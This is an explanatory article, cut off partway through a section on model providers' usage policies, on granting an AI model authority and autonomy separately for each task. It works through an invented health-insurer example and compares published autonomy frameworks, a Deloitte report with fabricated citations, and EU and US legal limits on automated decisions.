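# Granting an AI model authority task by task, according to risk and test results

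## Authority, autonomy and capability: the basic distinctions

Task-by-task authorisation of an AI model means deciding separately, for each kind of work an organisation might give the model, what the model may produce and whether a person must check the result before it takes effect. It is needed because a general-purpose language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, can do many different jobs in the same office, and mistakes in some of those jobs are much more serious than in others. The practice draws on two older fields, computer security and the study of how people work with automated machinery.

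In an invented example, a health insurer's claims department uses a single language model as an assistant. The assistant writes a letter to acknowledge each new claim and summarises long files for claims handlers. It could also read a file and recommend that the insurer deny the claim. The insurer decides for each task whether the assistant may do it unchecked. It allows this for the letters, because an apology and a second letter usually fix a mistake. A handler must compare each summary with the file before relying on it. For now, the assistant may not recommend denials at all, even to a handler who would review the recommendation. That task is high-consequence, because a patient who loses treatment through a wrong denial may suffer harm that no later correction can undo.

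The model is the same in all three cases. The insurer's answers differ because the tasks do.

### The terms

Authority is what an organisation allows a model to produce, decide or do. Capability is what tests or use show the model can do. The invented insurer's assistant might be quite good at recommending denials, and might agree with experienced handlers most of the time, but it would have no authority to recommend one until the insurer granted it. Evidence of capability can give the insurer a reason to do so.

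Autonomy is how independently the model may use its authority, ranging from a person approving every output to a person auditing the results afterwards. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for teams that use AI agents in computer security, separates authority from autonomy in the same way and divides autonomy into five levels. At L0 a person does all the work. At L1 the AI recommends and drafts, and a person performs every action. At L2 the AI acts, but only after a person approves the action. At L3 it acts alone within set limits while a person handles the exceptions, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits the results. The most important steps are from L1 to L2, where the AI begins to act, and from L2 to L3, where it begins to act without a person approving each action.

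A permission is one recorded grant: a task, a level of autonomy, limits, an accountable person and an expiry date. It contains two separate settings, one for what the model may produce and one for whether a person checks it first. For the invented insurer they look like this:

| Task | What the assistant may produce | Does a person check first? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | A finished letter to the claimant | No; staff audit letters afterwards |
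| Summarising a claim file | A draft summary for the handler | Yes, every time |
| Recommending a denial | Nothing | The question does not arise |

The insurer can change the assistant's autonomy or its authority without changing the other. If it stops checking the summaries, the assistant produces the same summaries with more autonomy, and the new danger is that nobody notices an error. If it keeps the check but lets the assistant end each summary with a view on whether to pay, the assistant has more authority at the same level of autonomy, and the danger is that a handler follows bad advice. Evidence that would justify one of these changes may have little bearing on the other.

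That second change turns a draft into a recommendation. A draft is text that a person must check and adopt before it takes effect. A recommendation is output that tells a person which decision to take. Both go to a person, but that does not make them equally safe. A handler who checks a draft summary compares it with the file, while a handler who receives a recommendation sees an answer before she has formed her own. An output's content and use determine which of the two it is, whatever the software calls it. A "summary" whose last line says the treatment is excluded under the policy is a recommendation. An acknowledgement letter labelled as a draft is not one if it is sent without anyone reading it.

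Without a written record, according to *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a team has to piece together what its AI may do from tool settings, operating instructions and the memory of whoever set the tools up. The framework assigns accountability to a role, so responsibility passes to the next person who holds the post. The holder must decide whether to renew, raise or lower each grant of authority.

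An organisation with hundreds of tasks can group them into tiers to avoid debating each one from scratch. A tier is a set of tasks with the same level of autonomy and the same checks.

### Why one setting for a whole model fails

An organisation that makes a single decision about a model has, in effect, one tier of authority for every task. Whichever task it designs that tier around, the tier will be wrong for some of the others.

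If the hypothetical insurer sets the assistant's autonomy for every task to suit the letters, recommendations to deny claims also go out unchecked. If it sets the rule to suit the denials, it bans the assistant, and staff go back to writing acknowledgement letters by hand. Having a person approve everything is arguably the worst of the three options, though it looks prudent. Handlers use the same approval button for a harmless letter and a decision about somebody's treatment. They spend time approving letters that don't need approval, and the assistant gains an authority over denials that the insurer never wanted to give it.

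*The Security Autonomy Matrix* illustrates the same problem with a security team's agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. The framework therefore lets an agent hold different levels of autonomy for different classes of action, so this one can read messages on its own but needs a person's approval to delete them.

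Security practitioners already trust AI more with some tasks than with others. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a computer security training and research organisation, 49% of respondents were confident in AI to classify threats without a human, and 30% were confident in it to confirm that a suspected threat was real (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). These opinions about reliability may be mistaken, but a single level of authority could not fit both.

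Too strict a rule also does harm beyond the lost work. Chris Cochran, a security executive at the SANS Institute whom Bromiley quotes, says that telling staff not to use AI leads them to use it secretly, which makes it harder to manage. This is one practitioner's experience and has not been measured, but it is plausible in an office where staff can easily open the tools in a browser.

A single setting is easy for staff to remember and for software to enforce, and it may be enough for an organisation that uses a model only for harmless work. Separate permissions need upkeep, and the boundaries between tasks are blurred. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* limits the burden by calling for a record only for AI actions where a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse.

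### Where the ideas come from

The oldest source of this approach is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that it reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes accidental misuse less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Four decades later, Levchenko (2017) reproduced the original page in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides for a computer security course.

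A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is just as useful for AI models. Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The system starts from no access and lists the conditions that permit it, instead of starting from open access and listing what to refuse. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse something it should have allowed, so people soon complain, while a faulty mechanism for excluding access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. At the invented insurer, any task without a recorded permission is refused. This includes a handler's request for a letter settling a complaint, if nobody has yet considered whether to allow that task.

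In the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may have access to something. Holding one therefore means having authority, which is close to the opposite of what "capability" means in discussions of AI.

Applying least privilege to a language model also requires permissions that specify what the model may produce. Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with access to information, but the insurer's assistant must read the whole claim file both to summarise it and to recommend a denial. An administrator who controls only what the assistant can open therefore cannot permit the summary while forbidding the recommendation.

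The idea of setting automation separately for each function comes from engineering psychology. Sheridan and Verplank had ranked automation on a single, influential ten-level scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later asked which of a system's functions designers should automate, and to what extent. They distinguished four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

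The level of automation can rise as well as fall from one step to the next. The invented insurer could let software collect the documents for a claim on its own, have the assistant summarise them under review, leave the choice to a handler, and then automate the posting of the decision. Automation would be high at the first and last steps and absent at the third. Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A handler who checks summaries has a different job from one who reads files, and may be better or worse at it.

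These functions have become harder to separate since 2000. Engineers could often build the display that gathered information and the component that chose an action as separate pieces of equipment. A language model can gather information, analyse it and give advice in one paragraph, so the organisation now has to set the boundaries between these functions itself.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most developed recent account of autonomy for AI agents. It defines an agent as software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper names five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

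To show that these levels do not depend on capability, Feng and colleagues hold one agent fixed and change only the user's role. The agent always has the same model, the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. A consultant comments and asks for changes while the agent plans and carries out the work, and may have no means of taking direct control. An approver does even less, mainly approving steps that the agent submits, and an observer watches the agent work.

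From this they conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The scenarios are sketches, not experiments, so the conclusion concerns what developers are free to choose. It is hard to dispute that developers can restrict autonomy, since they can require even a very strong agent to consult its user before every action. They can also give a weak agent a lot of autonomy, but capability still limits how much is wise. Feng and colleagues' own example of a less capable agent working autonomously involves simple, well-scoped tasks.

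They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Agency in this sense is close to authority, but limiting tools leaves the same gap as limiting access, because the insurer's assistant needs no extra tool to recommend a denial.

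An organisation should be cautious about using this scheme to set permissions, because an "approver" need not be a person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. The scheme also has no role for people who are affected by an output but are not users. In the invented insurer, the handler is the user, and the claimant, who loses the treatment, has none of the five roles. Level numbers also differ between frameworks. Feng and colleagues place the approver at level 4 of 5, while *The Security Autonomy Matrix* puts approval of each action at L2, the middle of its range.

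### How common explicit policies are

Good figures on task-by-task permissions are scarce. The nearest evidence is about AI policies in general, and only for security work. Bromiley reports that in the SANS survey, 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% described their use as informal, with no policy, and 13% wanted to use it but did not yet.

The survey drew 536 responses from security and IT professionals around the world, all from organisations that were adopting AI or planning to. SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, and several sell security products. A strict policy might apply one rule to every task, so the share of organisations with separate permissions for separate tasks is probably well below 41%. The survey cannot show whether insurers or hospitals do better than security teams.

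Half of the 57 senior security leaders who answered a separate set of questions reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, against 36% of practitioners who answered an identically worded question. The leaders' sample is small, and Bromiley suggests that the two groups may mean different things by "formal", or that some programmes may exist mainly on paper. Among practitioners, 63% named poor visibility into where their organisations use AI models, and what those models expose, as a governance challenge. Such organisations could start with the first step suggested in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* and fill in two or three rows with the authority their AI already has.

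## Sorting tasks by the cost of a mistake

Before an organisation can fill in those first rows, its staff have to list the model's outputs, trace each one to the people who use it, and rate how much harm a mistake in it could do. The rating leaves out how often the model makes mistakes, because that can change with every new version, while wrongly denying a patient's treatment does the same harm whichever model gave the advice.

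### Outputs and their uses

The list should name outputs rather than tools. At the invented insurer, "help with correspondence" could mean an acknowledgement, a request for medical records or a letter explaining a denial, and a mistake would do far more harm in some of these than in others. Samples of the assistant's recent work are a better guide to what belongs on the list than the supplier's list of features, since handlers may ask it for things that nobody planned.

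One text can have several uses. A handler may use a summary to find her way around a long file, while a manager reviewing a complaint relies on the same summary without opening the file. The insurer should list these as two tasks, because a mistake in the summary is much more likely to go unnoticed when the manager uses it.

The cost of a mistake depends on how an output is used, as Deloitte Australia learned in 2025. The consultancy had reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for enforcing the obligations of people on unemployment payments. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the official page for the final report, the review examined the system against policy, business rules and IT. The report cited works that do not exist and quoted a passage that is not in the court orders it cited.

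According to letters released by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), the department had assessed a business case and agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte later disclosed that it had also used generative AI for two tasks that the department called "publishing-related": summarising a legal case for formatting, and completing and formatting citations. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had probably contributed to the errors.

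The letters contain no mention of a similar assessment of the citation work, which looks clerical. Readers of an assurance review use its citations to check that the claims have support, so an invented source is false evidence, which is more serious than a formatting error.

The people checking the report also seem to have treated the footnotes as formatting. Three days before the report's final date of 4 July, DEWR staff sent Deloitte twelve comments on "formatting issues", all about broken links or page numbers. On 22 August, after an academic had alerted a journalist, Deloitte was asked whether the sources existed.

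The mistake was expensive and embarrassing, but people could correct it. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of the US$290,000 price. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report with a corrected version, and replaced it again in February 2026. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations, and nothing in the letters suggests that the false citations harmed anyone on unemployment payments.

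### Rating the cost

Five ratings cover most of what matters.

**Severity** is the harm that the worst plausible mistake would do to whoever it affects. At the hypothetical insurer, that person is usually the claimant, not the claims handler.

The insurer should rate **reversibility** by whether it can repair the harm, which is different from undoing the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. That is right about the actions but can mislead about the harm. For example, the insurer can't unsend an acknowledgement letter, but a second letter repairs most mistakes in it. A clerk can reverse a denial in the claims database within seconds, but by then the patient may have gone months without treatment.

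**The number of people affected** depends on whether a mistake repeats. A model that misreads a policy clause may do so in every file that contains it, so the insurer should count everyone the mistake could affect before someone stops it.

**How soon somebody would notice a mistake** depends on who sees the output and what they can compare it with. A claimant will spot a misspelt name in a letter, but she has no way of knowing that a summary left out her doctor's report.

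**How far the output settles the decision** is the rating that separates a draft from a recommendation. A useful test is how much work it takes to reject the output. If a handler would have to read the whole file and apply the policy herself to reject the assistant's answer, the answer has largely settled the decision.

A task is high-consequence if a mistake could cause serious or irreparable harm, so the insurer should not average these ratings, since several mild ones would hide a severe one. The other ratings help the insurer decide what kind of check could stop a mistake in time. The law may also put a task in a stricter category, whatever its ratings.

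For the invented insurer's three tasks, the ratings come out like this:

| | Acknowledging a claim | Summarising a claim file | Recommending a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible mistake | Wrong reference number or contact details | The fact that decides the claim is missing | Advice to deny a treatment that the policy covers |
| Severity | Low | Serious if the handler relies on the summary alone | Serious |
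| Can the insurer repair the harm? | Usually, with an apology and a second letter | Yes, until the handler decides; perhaps not afterwards | Perhaps not |
| People affected | One per letter, many if the mistake repeats | One per file, many if the same kind of fact keeps going missing | One per claim, many if the same misreading recurs |
| How soon would somebody notice? | Within days, often the claimant | At once if the handler reads the file, otherwise perhaps never | Perhaps only on appeal |
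| How far does it settle the decision? | Not at all | Partly, through the choice of facts | Almost entirely, if the handler agrees |
| Result | Sent unchecked, audited afterwards | Draft, checked every time | Not permitted for now |

The letter's low rating holds only as long as the letter just confirms that a claim has arrived. If the assistant could add a sentence about what the policy covers, a claimant might rely on it to book an operation. Limiting what an output can contain is therefore one way to make its mistakes less harmful.

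The summary is harder to classify because a mistake in it can lead to a wrongful denial, just as a bad recommendation can. A handler can catch either mistake before it affects the claimant, but she can check a summary without making the whole decision again. If handlers stopped comparing summaries with files, the insurer would have to treat summaries as high-consequence too.

### How published frameworks treat advice

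Most published schemes rate an AI system mainly by what it can access and change. A recommendation to deny a claim is a good test of these schemes because it is only text and changes no system.

The simplest schemes don't separate tasks by how serious a mistake would be. In *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a September 2026 opinion piece in FedScoop, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes three levels of AI authority for US government agencies. The lowest covers any AI that reads approved information and proposes outputs while a person remains responsible for acting. That level would include both summarizing a policy memo and recommending that somebody be denied treatment.

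*The Security Autonomy Matrix* is more detailed. It combines the five levels of autonomy described earlier, L0 to L4, with five classes of action:

| Class | What the AI does | Why the class needs its own level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Queries data, such as logs or mailboxes | A wrong query changes nothing but can expose sensitive data |
| Write | Changes something that it can change back itself | People can recover from a mistake once they notice it |
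| Send | Communicates with anyone outside the team | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Commits money, credits or quota | The AI can use up a budget before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removes or destroys something that it cannot restore itself | The loss may be permanent |

To tell a write from a delete, a team lists every change the action makes inside the system. The action is a write if the AI could undo all of them in that system with the authority it already has, and a delete otherwise. Cutting a computer off from the network is a write because the AI can reconnect it. Stopping a running program is a delete because restarting it does not bring back what was in its memory.

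A backup does not change an action's class in this test. Even if a team can restore purged emails from a saved copy, the purge is still a delete, and the team records the copy as a safeguard. Otherwise any team could reclassify a dangerous action by adding a means of recovery, and the classification would be wrong if the recovery failed. The safeguard can still justify more autonomy. For example, an agent may reasonably move suspect emails to quarantine on its own if they can be recovered.

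An action that spans several classes takes the lowest of their levels. Suppose the insurer let software record decisions within set limits (L3) but required approval for every letter about a decision (L2). A single command that recorded a denial and notified the claimant would be both a write and a send, so a person would have to approve it.

A recommendation to deny treatment falls at L1 because a person performs the action. One of the framework's sample rows likewise assigns "Spend L1" to an AI that recommends how much to pay outside researchers who report security flaws. Drafts are also at L1, so the level does not distinguish a draft letter from advice to refuse treatment. The test for deletes has a similar gap because it considers only changes inside the system. Recording a denial therefore counts as a write, even if the patient never gets the treatment. These gaps matter more in insurance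 than in computer security, where much of the damage happens inside the systems.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- autonomy
- the scope of its decisions
- whether its actions chain together
- what actions it may perform
- how many systems it reaches
- how widely a failure would spread
- how long its memory lasts
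- reversibility
- control over other agents
- the sensitivity of its data
- harm through accumulation
- the routes by which data can leave.

A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so a serious risk cannot disappear in an average.

"Read-only or advisory" work gets the lowest score for permitted actions. In one of the paper's illustrations, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but still reaches the top tier, because some such systems use clinical or financial records and so score 3 for data sensitivity. The same advice based on less sensitive data would be in the middle tier. At the invented insurer, ARC would put summaries and recommendations in the top tier because both draw on medical files, so the tiers would not help the insurer distinguish between them.

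The scoring seems doubtful in another of the illustrations, where an agent that executes payments and claims reaches only the middle tier, below the system that only advises. The agent scores 1 for permitted actions, although the rubric reserves a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Liu and colleagues present the scores as illustrative and name subjectivity as a main limitation. ARC may still be useful as a checklist, since its dimensions include risks that an insurer could easily forget.

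Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, come closest to the distinction the insurer needs. Their lowest level of independence, Assist, lets an AI retrieve, summarise or present information, but not recommend a course of action. Recommend is a separate level above it. They state that recommendations can have consequential effects even if the AI executes nothing.

These levels are only labels for a more exact document, called the operating envelope. It lists what the AI may and may not do, which approvals it needs, which data and tools it may use, how long its authority lasts, when it must escalate a case, and when it loses its authority. The insurer could use an envelope to let the AI write summaries but not give any view on whether to pay a claim. In the paper's fictional example, a bank's assistant may prepare payments for a client to approve, but credit scoring and decisions about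 who qualifies for a product are outside its scope.

AI-GRACE puts all recommendations at the same level, Recommend, whether the advice is which file to open first or to deny a claim. The organisation has to judge the difference on its own risk scale. Cuneo and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

Tomašev and colleagues would treat the two pieces of advice differently, because their list of task characteristics includes criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and verifiability (how hard it is to check the result). They suggest standing permissions for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, they would grant access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. A recommendation's text is as reversible as any draft, so the argument for strict treatment has to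 be based on criticality.

When nobody can readily check a task's output, *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes splitting the task until somebody can check each piece. The insurer's assistant could quote the relevant policy clause, list the treatments claimed and list the documents that bear on the clause. A handler could check each item against its source and then draw the conclusion herself. This would give the insurer much of the benefit of a recommendation with less of the danger, though the assistant's selection of documents could still steer the handler. The paper presents a design without experiments, and much of it concerns AI agents that hand work to one another.

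An insurer could reasonably use AI-GRACE's distinction between assisting and recommending, add a criticality rating, and apply the Matrix to tasks where the assistant acts.

### What software teams do

Some organisations already divide authority in roughly this way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. The practitioners worked in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking, government and business software. Several described giving AI wide authority to write code but little over architecture, the choice of a system's main parts and how they fit together.

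At an educational technology company, models wrote code and reviewed code by other models, while people kept control of architecture. A company that modernises old business software let agents analyse and rebuild systems autonomously but reserved high-stakes architectural decisions for people. In driver-assistance software for cars, AI had little authority over whole-system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over reworking small modules.

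The cost of a mistake would explain this pattern well. Tests can expose a faulty function within minutes, whereas the flaws in a poor architecture may not become apparent until years of work depend on it. But the interviews do not establish that this was the companies' reason, and some organisations set different limits. Several that build safety-critical systems restricted AI to completing short pieces of code. A national digital service let agents help write requirements, code and tests, and analyse legal documents.

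Bosch and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and by approaching people in under-represented fields. They did not aim for a representative sample, and their findings rest on what practitioners said about their own organisations. The findings show that setting authority task by task is workable in some software teams, but not how common it is or whether it prevents failures.

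### Hard cases

Sometimes nobody knows how a draft will be used. A handler at the invented insurer might ask for a paragraph explaining how the policy treats experimental therapies, which she could then put in a private note, a letter to a claimant or the grounds for a denial. The Matrix requires a person to inspect and approve every run of a piece of code if the team cannot predict what it will do, and a similar rule would suit this text.

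The equivalent for text is to rate a draft by the most serious use that the organisation has not ruled out. Taken literally, this rule would make nearly every paragraph high-consequence, because staff can paste text anywhere. The insurer can avoid this by writing the permitted use into the permission, for example "internal notes only", and treating any other use as a new task with its own rating. The limit works only as far as staff respect it. Deloitte's summary of a legal case was nominally for formatting, but the published report contained a faulty case summary that Deloitte later had to revise.

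A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a policy covers a costly drug only after a cheaper one has failed, and a specialist's letter deep in the file records that failure. If the summary leaves the letter out, a handler who relies on it will deny the claim. That summary wouldn't count as a recommendation under any of the frameworks, yet it has settled the decision. The handler could look up an invented fact, but she can find an omission only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

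The insurer can make omissions easier to see by specifying what every summary must contain. It might require a line for each document in the file and an entry for each condition in the relevant clause, with "no evidence found" where the assistant finds none. A handler who reads "no evidence found" beside the condition about the cheaper drug knows what to look for. This will not catch every omission, and drafts can influence readers in subtler ways, so the insurer still needs to compare summaries with the file.

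Finally, many small permitted steps can add up to one large decision. Suppose the insurer lets the assistant request missing documents, record whether they have arrived, send one reminder and close files that have been inactive for a set period. Each step looks administrative, and the insurer can reopen a closed file. But if the assistant asks for a document that the claimant's hospital no longer holds, the steps together end her claim and deny her payment without anyone at the insurer having decided to do so.

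Rating each step separately would miss this. The Matrix's rule for combined actions would miss it too, because it covers a single action that spans several classes, not a series of actions spread over weeks. ARC at least raises the issue, with its dimensions for chained actions and accumulated harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permissions as machine-readable rules, so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many grants before they come into force. Cuneo and colleagues require whoever authorises an operating envelope to consider the sequence of actions and the total exposure as well as each action alone.

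The invented insurer could do this by working backwards from the outcomes that hurt claimants most. It would list every way a claim can end without payment, including withdrawal, expiry and closure for inactivity, and trace the steps that lead to each one. Any series of steps the assistant could complete alone should get the same rating as a denial. The simplest remedy is usually to give one of those steps to a person. In this case, the assistant could keep requesting documents and sending reminders, while a handler decides whether to close the file.

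## Limits set by law and by model providers' terms

A ceiling is the most autonomy a task may ever receive, however good the test results. An organisation can set its own ceilings, but legislators and model providers have already set some. An organisation should look for these before testing, because there is little point in gathering evidence for a permission it cannot grant.

Many of these rules distinguish between preparing a decision and making it, but they place the boundary at different points. Several rules that look relevant to the invented insurer do not bind it.

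### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, permits "high-risk" systems but imposes extra duties on them, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Article 6(3) exempts a system from this category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system qualifies if its provider intends it only for one of four kinds of work. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of each. Artificialintelligenceact.eu and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce these examples.

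| Exempt work | Example from recital 53 | Similar work in an insurer's office |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories | Filing a hospital invoice under the right claim |
| Improving the result of work that a person has completed | Adjusting the tone of a document somebody has drafted | Putting a handler's finished letter into plainer language |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern | Listing last month's denials that look out of line with earlier ones |
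| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing and searching files | Finding every document that mentions a certain drug |

The exemption for detecting patterns covers only checks on an assessment that a person has already completed, and the system must not replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. A tool that warned a handler, before she had made up her mind, that her planned denial was unusual would probably not be exempt.

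The exemption for preparatory work rests on the recital's assumption that the output has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That assumption is easy to accept for a search index but harder to accept for a summary, which can determine the outcome of a claim if it leaves out the decisive letter.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. Listing the documents in a claimant's file does not evaluate her, but generating a statement that she appears to exaggerate her symptoms does. A provider could not make a tool that generates such statements exempt by describing it as preparatory.

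The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that, under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the decision. Software that only supports a recruiter's decision is one example, but software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it may be exempt. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people. The draft may change, but it gives little reason to expect that doubtful cases will be exempt.

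Most organisations have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

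A more basic question for an insurer is whether Annex III covers its claims work at all. The annex lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims handling by private insurers. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide eligibility for public benefits and healthcare. The same recommendation to deny treatment could therefore be high-risk in a public scheme but not in a private one, even though the patient could lose the same treatment in both. An insurer that based its risk ratings on the AI Act alone would rate pricing a policy as riskier than refusing to cover an operation.

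### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to private insurers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to pay for someone's treatment would almost certainly have such an effect.

Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health insurer therefore cannot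 rely on the insurance contract alone to justify automatic denials.

In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of the argument that Article 22 does not cover recommendations because a person makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. The agency described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it just supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

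The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from the bank, which made the formal decision without being able to explain the score, or from the agency, which could explain it but claimed to have decided nothing.

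An insurer whose handlers nearly always follow the assistant's advice should take this seriously, although SCHUFA concerned one company relying on another's score, whereas the invented insurer's assistant and handlers work in the same department. European data protection authorities reach much the same result for a single organisation. Under their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from somebody with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

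The other reservation is that the Court set no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence of strong reliance, because handlers would also agree with advice that was usually right. Whether they read the file and reach their own view matters more.

The Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package on data and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Freshfields, that package is still being negotiated, and an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

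### Rules in the United States

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, is the most direct rule for a health insurer. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

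SB 1120 also requires that the AI tool not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, that regulators be able to inspect it, and that the insurer periodically review its performance. These duties imply that the law allows AI in the process, so an AI system may advise the professional but cannot replace her. Denials on other grounds, such as a policy that lapsed before treatment, fall outside the rule on medical necessity.

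Federal agencies have a different test, set out in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person signs the decision, because the output can still be its principal basis. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and give those affected a way to appeal.

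"Principal basis" is probably a harder test to meet than the AI Act's "materially influencing". A summary that omits one letter may influence a decision without being its main basis. The memorandum does not bind private insurers, though they can apply the same test.

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the conditions in revised guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. The software must work from medical information without analysing medical images or signals, support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let her independently review the basis of each recommendation so that she does not have to rely primarily on it. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation did not qualify. Under the 2026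 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The guidance does not limit how much authority the invented insurer can give its model, because the same statute separately excludes administrative software that handles claims and determines eligibility for benefits. But its condition that a reviewer be able to review the basis for a recommendation is worth copying. A reviewer who sees only "Deny: not medically necessary" has nothing to check. She has a fair chance of finding a mistake if the recommendation also includes the policy clause, the relevant passages from the file and the evidence against denial.

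Regulators can also relax a limit for a single organisation, as Utah did by agreement for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

### What model providers require

An organisation that uses a commercial model must also follow the provider's usage policy, and can lose access to the model if it doesn't. Anthropic has revised its policy, effective 12 November 2026, and OpenAI has revised its own, effective 20 November 2026.

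Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets conditions for "High-risk AI Recommendations" in eleven areas. The insurance entry covers underwriting and pricing, claim outcomes, decisions on coverage or medical necessity, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy. Before anyone uses such a recommendation to implement a decision, a qualified person with authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the decision. The organisation must also clearly tell the person affected that it used AI, though it need not name the model.

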